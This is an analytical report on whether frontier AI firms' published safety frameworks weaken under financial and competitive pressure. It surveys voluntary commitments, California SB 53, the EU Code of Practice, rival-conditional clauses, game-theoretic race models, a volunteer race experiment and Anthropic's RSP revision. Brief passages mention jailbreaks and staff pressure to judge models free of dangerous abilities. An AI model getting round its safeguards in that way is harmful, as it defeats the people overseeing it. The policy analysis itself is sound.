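# Do AI Firms' Safety Commitments Weaken Under Financial Pressure? What Can Be Measured

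## AI firms' safety commitments, their finances, and the two methods

A safety commitment is a public statement in which an AI firm binds itself, strongly or weakly, to a safety practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or holding it back if the tests go badly. The firms that build the most capable AI models have made such commitments since 2023 and have loosened many of them. Critics blame money and competition, while the firms give other reasons, for example that they now understand the risks better. Measurement can help with part of this dispute, because the commitments and much of the financial news that might have affected them are dated.

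### The promises

AI firms made their earliest joint safety promises on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The eight commitments are short and general. They include testing models before release, guarding model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) against theft, and telling the public what a model can and cannot do. The same day, the Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the firms or hold them to account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments and concluded that future commitments need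 clearer definitions and some means of public verification.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen firms agreed to a more demanding set of commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each firm promised to publish a safety framework, a standing document on severe risks, by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what the firm would do if a risk reached them. The firms promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. A firm may change its approach if it publicly announces the change and gives its reasons. A revision, meaning the replacement of one published version of a framework with the next, is therefore not a breach in itself.

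METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve firms had published frameworks by December 2025. Some signatories had missed the deadline. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Six of the firms that published frameworks come up most often in the dispute over whether commitments have weakened. The version counts below come from *Silent Revision* (2026), for which Zhu collected every public version that could still be retrieved.

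| Firm | Safety framework | Labelled public versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 4 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 5 |

### Inside a framework

Most of these documents follow the same plan. The firm names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, promises to test whether a model has reached it, and states what must happen if it has. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes at length, applies this plan to biological and chemical weapons.

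A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the same novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

OpenAI promises tests that draw out a model's abilities well enough to show whether it has reached the threshold. A careless test would make a dangerous model look safe. Some evaluators work with biologists to write long questions, then compare the model's answers with those of experts. Anthropic has also run trials that measure how much novices benefit from access to a model.

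If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and must apply suitable security controls during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model at this threshold must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

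A small edit anywhere in this chain can change what the firm has committed to do. If OpenAI replaced "novice" with "trained biologist", for example, fewer models would count as dangerous, even if nothing else in the document changed. Zhu treats as a commitment any statement in which a firm commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things: its scope, its threshold, the person or body responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the firm will disclose, or the consequence. A weakening is a material change, including outright removal, that leaves the firm bound to less than before. Rewording that alters none of the six does not count as a weakening.

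### What the law now requires

Most risk management in the AI industry is still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues observed in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026). But two legal regimes now apply to firms' safety frameworks.

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These firms must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. A firm that makes a "material modification", which the act does not define, must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. California's attorney general can sue a firm for up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

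The act leaves the content of the framework largely to the firm. It lists ten topics, such as thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment, and requires the firm to describe its approach to each, but it does not set any thresholds itself. A firm can therefore be penalized for breaking a strict promise, but it meets its duty on revisions if it first rewrites the promise, then publishes and justifies the new wording. As a result, a firm that expects to miss a commitment has a reason to revise it beforehand.

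The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

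The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to adopt a framework and assess it at least every twelve months once its model is on the market. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. The firm must send the full text to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, within five business days of approving it internally. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code sets more requirements for the framework's content than the Californian act does. The framework must be at least state of the art and include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. But the firm still draws up the tiers and decides, with reasons, which risks it will accept.

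Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The two regimes are useful for studying revisions because they produce dated texts and stated reasons, but they also set deadlines, which can prompt revisions unrelated to money.

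### Where the firms' money comes from

Financial pressure here means a condition that makes delay or safety spending more costly to a firm. A cash shortage is the clearest example. Disappointing earnings can also create this pressure, as can a rival's launch if the firm now loses customers with each month of further testing. How a firm comes under this pressure depends on who pays for its models.

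Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are large listed companies that can fund AI with revenue from their other businesses. Their quarterly accounts and daily share prices reflect the whole company, so a bad quarter in advertising is weak evidence of how much longer the company will be willing to fund its AI work.

OpenAI and Anthropic funded their growth through private rounds, in which a firm sells new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. xAI did the same until the rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Between rounds, outsiders have no market price and learn about a firm's cash position mainly from leaks and announcements. When a private firm lists its shares, it starts publishing regular accounts and its shares get a daily price, though that price has little history at first. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026.

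The start-ups seem more exposed to financial pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of compulsory insurance for AI firms, describes many of them as running enormous losses despite large revenues, and so rapidly using up their "runway", the time before their cash runs out. It infers that their owners and managers probably feel pressure to survive on top of the race for market share. That is a reasonable guess about motive, but it doesn't include the dates when the pressure rose or fell, which a test would need.

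### Two methods and one question

An event study compares an outcome during a short period around a dated event (the event window) with the outcome expected had the event not happened. Finance researchers usually apply the method to share prices. They subtract the movement explained by the general market and call the remainder the abnormal return. To apply the method to safety commitments, researchers would choose a pressure event, such as an earnings miss or a rival's launch, and look for unusual changes in the firm's commitments afterwards.

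Commitment tracking means recording or grading firms' commitments, or comparing them over time. Zhu compares two successive versions of a framework and notes whether each commitment in the earlier version stayed the same, grew stronger, grew weaker or disappeared in the later one. Other trackers grade firms at a single date, as the scoring of the White House commitments did.

The two methods belong together because tracking supplies the outcome that an event study would compare. They are meant to test whether, after financial pressure, a firm is more likely to weaken any commitment in a given period, weakens more commitments, or weakens them further than it would have without the pressure. Let Y₁ be the number of commitments that a firm would weaken in a certain quarter under pressure, and Y₀ the number it would weaken in that same quarter without pressure. The effect of the pressure is Y₁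 − Y₀. Because the quarter happens only once, a researcher can observe at most one of these numbers and has to estimate the other from other quarters or other firms.

Arguments about AI firms often treat three claims as one: that a firm weakened a commitment after financial pressure, that weakening and pressure are correlated, and that pressure caused the weakening. An example with invented numbers shows how much these claims differ. Six firms observed over twelve quarters give 72 firm-quarters, of which 24 are under financial pressure and 48 are calm. Firms weaken a commitment in eight of the pressured quarters and eight of the calm ones.

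A critic can show that a commitment weakened after financial pressure with a single case and the dates of both events. Each of the eight such cases here would make a persuasive news story. But a firm in a fast-moving industry has usually had some bad financial news recently, so almost any revision will have followed some.

Measuring the correlation between financial pressure and weakened commitments requires data from calm quarters as well as pressured ones. Firms weakened commitments in 8 of 24 pressured quarters (33%) and 8 of 48 calm quarters (17%), so the rate was twice as high under pressure. All eight news stories would still have been true if firms had weakened commitments in 16 calm quarters, but the two rates would have been equal.

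Showing that financial pressure caused the revisions requires still more evidence. Perhaps the pressured quarters were mostly ones in which a firm was finishing a large new model. Training it would have drained the firm's cash, and its test results would have given the safety staff grounds to rewrite old thresholds. The new model would then be a confounder, a factor that contributes to both the pressure and the revision, and the doubled rate might vanish in a comparison of quarters with equally large models. A test that looks only at revisions made after a cash shortage becomes public could also miss a real effect, because a firm that sees the shortage coming may loosen its framework months earlier.

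No published study appears to directly test the link between financial pressure and AI firms' safety commitments. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) comes closest. It is a comparative case study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, based on governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to describe what happens when ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Across the four firms, Frimpong finds that reviewers lost authority and had fewer ways to escalate concerns, the firms rushed to deploy, and responsibility was scattered among departments. Frimpong concludes that competition can weaken oversight even in firms with established procedures.

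The study makes that mechanism more plausible but cannot show how often it operates. It examines competition in general and does not measure any firm's finances. The outcome it studies is the influence of ethics staff, which can shrink while every published commitment stays the same. Frimpong also chose firms that face intense competition, so the study has no firms under less competition for comparison, and describes the design as better suited to exploring how organisations work than to establishing particular causes. Zhu, by contrast, counts weakened commitments revision by revision but has no financial data to compare with the count.

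## The view that commitments give way to money and competition

People who blame money and competition argue mainly from incentives. They say that firms in a race would loosen their safety commitments even if everyone who worked there were sincere. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI firms' policies, makes this argument at length. "Any company that pauses or slows development loses ground to competitors who won't," writes Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Firms write their own rules and judge whether they have kept them, and the rules become more expensive to keep as the commercial stakes rise. Gallagher does not accuse the firms' staff of negligence.

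*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected outside experts' reactions to OpenAI's April 2025 revision. "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure—not safety," wrote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that a "race to the bottom" was speeding up. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Etzioni's concern was money, while Marcus and Tegmark were talking about competition, which is the subject of most of the evidence below. Several experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the firm of quietly reducing its commitments but was glad overall to see the update.

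People at Anthropic have described this pressure. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has written of strong pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities.

### From outside money to a weaker promise

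The financial part of the argument starts with who pays for training. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made this argument in July 2024, predicting that frameworks like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher).

A firm needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power to stay among the leaders. A start-up cannot pay for that from sales alone, so it depends on investors and on the companies that own the data centres. These backers could put their money or machines elsewhere, so the firm has to persuade them that it will release and sell what they paid for. Microsoft's shareholders, for instance, could fairly object if the company spent billions on a model that its developer then did not release. Hermle and Leicht conclude that even a firm founded for the sake of safety must act like a profit maximizer to keep its funding. The events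 of November 2023 lend this some support. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

An AI firm that pauses loses the revenue from the delayed model. It may also lose customers who move to a rival and stay there, which makes it harder to raise the next round of funding. OpenAI now argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

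The fine for breaking a promise can be small compared with a firm's revenue. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion when California's maximum penalty was $1 million per violation. At that rate, Anthropic would take in enough to cover one maximum penalty in about half an hour.

A firm can avoid even that consequence by rewriting the promise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews proposed changes to the document and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The board may reverse the decision, but nobody outside the firm has to agree to it. Zhu points out that the laws in California and the EU do not require a firm to list every commitment it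 has changed. A reader may therefore have to compare the two versions to find the changes.

Anthropic has gone further in separating its promises from its legal duties. Shortly before the Californian act took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for that law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If Gallagher is right, the law holds Anthropic to the thinner document, and the firm can revise the stricter Responsible Scaling Policy more freely.

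This argument is weakest in what it assumes about investors' power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, show that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profits, but let others override those investors and decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. An investor in either firm therefore can't simply order it to release a model. Investors can refuse to contribute next time, though, and that threat matters more to a firm with six months of cash than to one with five years' worth. The argument about investor pressure therefore applies to particular periods, such as when a firm is short of cash, which makes it testable.

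### Shareholders and staff with shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). With that much new cash, it has little need to please investors until it next raises money. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, expects pressure to come through the share price and shareholders.

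Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will then have reasons to press the company. Many of those investors are employees: Anthropic's staff of 5,300 hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. If a delayed release lowered the price by 5%, the employees' shares would lose almost $12 billion in value. Employees held shares before the listing too, but now they can see the price every day, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

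Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints four of the company's seven directors, is a safeguard against this kind of pressure. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Tallarita imagines a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of further tests. In this scenario, the founders and staff side against the trustees and neutralize their control.

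This is a forecast about a company that has been public for about two weeks, and Tallarita points to no commitment that Anthropic has weakened because of its share price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to such concerns on the day of the listing. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe, and said that the money strengthened the firm's resolve. This dispute is unusually easy to follow up because Anthropic now has a daily share price, regular accounts and a long record of framework revisions.

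### Clauses that depend on rivals

The plainest evidence that competition matters is that three leading firms have adopted framework provisions that make their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do.

OpenAI added its provision in April 2025 and announced it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), under the heading of responding to shifts in the frontier landscape. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

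The conditions make the clause narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models and permits weaker safeguards for them, but it still requires some safeguards. Rivals' models can also affect a release without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other firms' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this affects a decision.

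Google DeepMind included a provision on risk relative to competitors in its framework in September 2025. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its new commitment is to delay only while it has a significant lead. Anthropic's condition is much easier to meet than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to show that a rival released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, whereas Anthropic need not delay if the race is close, even if every rival is careful.

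These clauses show that firms want room to respond to one another, but their connection to finance is less direct, because even a firm with unlimited money could have a good reason to adopt them. Suppose a rival's model already gives novices the help they need to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's safeguards then stop only those novices who cannot use the rival's model, so strict safeguards prevent less harm than before and still burden legitimate users. This reasoning would hold even if OpenAI lost no customers. But a rival's launch can also reduce a firm's revenue, and the firm may then find the same clause convenient. The clause's wording alone is not enough to determine the firm's motive.

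OpenAI's provision at least requires the firm to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it makes. The provision may not last in its present form. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the firm was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still relied on the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, when it declared Astra its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

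### A model of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. The first to build AGI gets a large reward, and a firm improves its chance of being first by spending more on speed. Spending on safety slows the firm down but reduces the probability of a catastrophe, which would harm every firm regardless of who caused it.

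If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole spends more of it on speed. A simplified race with invented numbers shows why. Let n equally rich firms each choose the share of resources, s, to spend on speed. A firm's chance of arriving first equals its part of the total spending on speed. If it does arrive first, the probability of catastrophe equals its own s. A winner that avoids catastrophe earns 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. When each firm makes its best choice given the choices of the others, they all settle on

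s = (n − 1) / (3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

With more rivals, a cautious firm is less likely to win and more likely to suffer from someone else's haste, so it gains less from caution. In the race among five, every firm has a negative expected payoff. A firm that dropped out would do even worse, at −0.29, because the other four would continue and it would still be exposed to a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar in their fuller model, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value above a critical number of firms. The firms still race "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

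A credible commitment can help because rivals respond to it. In the simplified race between two firms, suppose one makes a binding commitment to spend only 10% on speed. Its rival can then be more careful too, and the rival's best reply is to cut its own spending on speed from 20% to about 15.5%. The risk of catastrophe drops from 20% to about 13%. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and the rival's rises to 0.38.

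Once the rival has slowed down, however, the committed firm could raise its payoff to 0.27 by abandoning the promise and spending about 18% on speed. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down. The benefit therefore depends on a promise that the firm cannot easily take back, and a framework that its chief executive can rewrite is not such a promise. This may be the critics' best argument, because it doesn't assume that anyone at the firm is greedy and it explains why an executive might sincerely ask for regulation while racing. UChicago News quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

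The model gives less support to the critics' claim about money. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. An industry-wide shortage should therefore increase the risk in a small market and reduce it in a crowded one. These results don't cover the most important case for an event study, in which one firm runs short of cash while its rivals remain well funded.

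### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, far more than the rounds paid.

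A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe would lose everything nine times out of ten.

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The results about competition come from exploratory analyses made after the experiment, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as confirmed findings.

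The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The result was fairly stable across the main analyses, but the planned analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, gave a smaller ratio of about 1.3 that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

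The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out the player's first choice. In simpler analyses, which assumed that position mattered equally after every kind of round, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment therefore supports the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals better than the idea that falling behind causes it.

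Not much of this carries over directly to AI firms. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. No player ran short of cash or answered to investors, and none had customers, regulators or a reputation to worry about. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt the public. The players also made no promises, so the experiment could not test whether promises weaken. In a firm, committees, lawyers and a board review decisions, which might dampen a reflex to imitate or might give it a respectable justification. The experiment makes one part of the critics' mechanism more plausible in people generally, but does not measure its size in firms.

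### What the view predicts

If the mechanism is right, weakened commitments should cluster around certain events. The critics have not put their predictions this way, but their arguments imply the following.

| Event | Firms most affected | When the weakening should come |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a stronger or less guarded model | All the leading firms, especially those with clauses about rivals | In the weeks or months after the release |
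| Cash runs low before a funding round or listing | OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI before SpaceX bought it | Before the firm raises the money, perhaps before outsiders hear of the shortage |
| The share price falls after a delay or bad results | Anthropic since its listing, and other firms whose staff hold many shares | Within the next few quarters |
| A profitable new model nears a danger threshold | Any firm whose framework would force a delay | Between the early tests and the release |

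The prediction about cash is the most useful for separating the effects of money and competition. A rival's launch puts pressure on both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but a cash shortage should matter much less at Google DeepMind because Alphabet has other income. If all the leading firms weaken their commitments after rivals' launches but none does when its own cash runs low, Marcus would be right about competitive pressure, and Etzioni's suspicion about revenue would have little support.

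Financial pressure should also weaken commitments more when keeping them costs the firm more. Promises to pause, delay a release or run long tests take time and reduce sales, while a promise to publish the name of a responsible officer costs almost nothing. A revision that loosens both kinds equally looks more like a general rewrite than a response to financial pressure.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety commitments always give way to money. The firm had reason to look profitable because it had filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, according to NPR. Yet by August it had adopted new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin reported. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it described as a competitive disadvantage. These steps followed a security incident and a model near the Critical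 threshold, and in September Altman said that the listing would be delayed. OpenAI's conduct is still consistent with the narrower claim that financial pressure makes weakening more likely.

A critic could easily use events from the same months to argue the opposite. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a month after it filed for a listing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, reorganizing staff is not the same as weakening a commitment.

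Timing is the least settled part of the view. Gallagher, Marcus and Tallarita set no limit on how long after an event a firm could weaken a commitment and still be responding to that event. A chief executive who can approve a revision alone could act within weeks, which favours a short event window. A firm that waits for its annual review might take a year, but a window that long would include almost every revision a firm makes, whatever its cause.

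## The views that revisions have other causes or that money protects safety

A firm may also rewrite a promise because the promise was bad. Anthropic argued this in February 2026, when it dropped its central commitment to pause.

### Rules that needed correcting

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the safeguards required for models with dangerous abilities. Its ASL-3 level dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. The policy had left the higher levels mostly undefined, and Anthropic hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time its models reached those levels.

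When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained why parts of this plan had failed. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

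Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards were more than any single company could implement alone. RAND, a research institute, had described a security standard that could stop the most capable state hackers, but judged it "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic points out that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. Instead, it divided the policy into measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

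An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument that some rules are useless when only one firm follows them. If five firms each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. If one firm pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 7.8%. But the paused firm's customers, investors and staff may move to the other four and speed up their work. If that raises each one's risk to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6% and the pause has achieved nothing. A firm far ahead of the others controls more of the total risk, so there is some logic in promising to delay only while in the lead.

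Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a longer and more personal defence on the day of the release. He gives politics less weight than the company did. He argues that the lack of regulation was already well known by 2026, and that the policy changed mainly because the old version had design flaws.

The flaw Karnofsky describes most fully is in the incentives inside the company. Anthropic's staff had a difficult but reachable goal of making models resist "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The policy got busy departments to cooperate on this goal, and Karnofsky believes the models became more robust as a result. But Karnofsky saw no way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves in time except by pausing development, possibly for years. On this account, the security goal created less urgency than the jailbreak goal because it seemed out of reach,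 and staff could gamble on long shots or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

The old rules also affected how Anthropic judged its models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

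Both sides can use this testimony because they agree that an expensive consequence gives a firm a reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. Critics see an insider's confirmation that commercial interests distort safety judgements, and their remedy is an outside judge or a promise that the firm can't escape. Karnofsky would remove the automatic consequence so that staff can report a danger honestly. Both sides can also use Jared Kaplan's remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead", either as an admission that competition led the firm to break its promise or as a reason why the promise had stopped doing any good.

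The two explanations also overlap. Karnofsky wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for a given amount of "business pain", so the commercial cost of a rule is part of the case for changing it. But a pause would have been very expensive for Anthropic in any month of 2025, whether or not it had just raised money. An event study can detect financial pressure only if it rises and falls, and a constant cost could shape every revision without producing any pattern in the dates.

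The history of the revision partly supports Karnofsky's account. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the release, so pressure in the final weeks before the release cannot have started it, though it might have hastened the decision. Anthropic had also already met the ASL-3 requirements when it dropped the harder ones. Critics can reply that, as they predicted, the company kept its promises while they were affordable and withdrew the expensive ones before they applied. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

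Another objection is that people understood the policy as a binding promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it did bind the company. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a firm won't follow in practice. It also warns that other firms may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A justified revision at one firm could therefore still lead to weaker commitments at others.

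### Money that pays for caution

Dario Amodei said the listing had strengthened Anthropic's resolve, which reflects a broader argument that commercial success makes a firm better able to put safety first. NPR reported that he also promised the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how a successful firm could also improve its rivals. When a sought-after researcher joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the firms they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those firms nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company. On this view, a careful firm needs commercial success to have much influence.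 He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but believes his mechanism is a powerful way to counteract it.

Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A recent example came eleven days after the listing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

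This was more than some close observers had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The delay counts against the prediction that a listing quickly makes a firm less cautious. It is weaker evidence that money made the caution possible, since OpenAI paused training in September without having listed.

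Even before the listing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It could afford a two-month delay, but it still needed its revenue to keep growing to meet those commitments.

### Customers who pay for reliability

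Business customers have their own reason to want safe models. A travel agency with a chatbot on its website can lose money and reputation if the bot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the agency should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy (2026) formalizes this example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to m competing firms. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add safety data of its own before it decides how much to sell. More data means fewer accidents, so a firm's cost for each unit it sells is

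c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's data (including a small baseline) and k is the firm's. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly data reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those captured sales benefit the agency but not the agencies as a group. Each one therefore wants more safety data than would maximize their combined profit. The benefit that a firm sees in lower costs exceeds the benefit to the group by a factor of

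(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The table gives the effect on safety data for γ = 0.5 and β = 1, values chosen for illustration.

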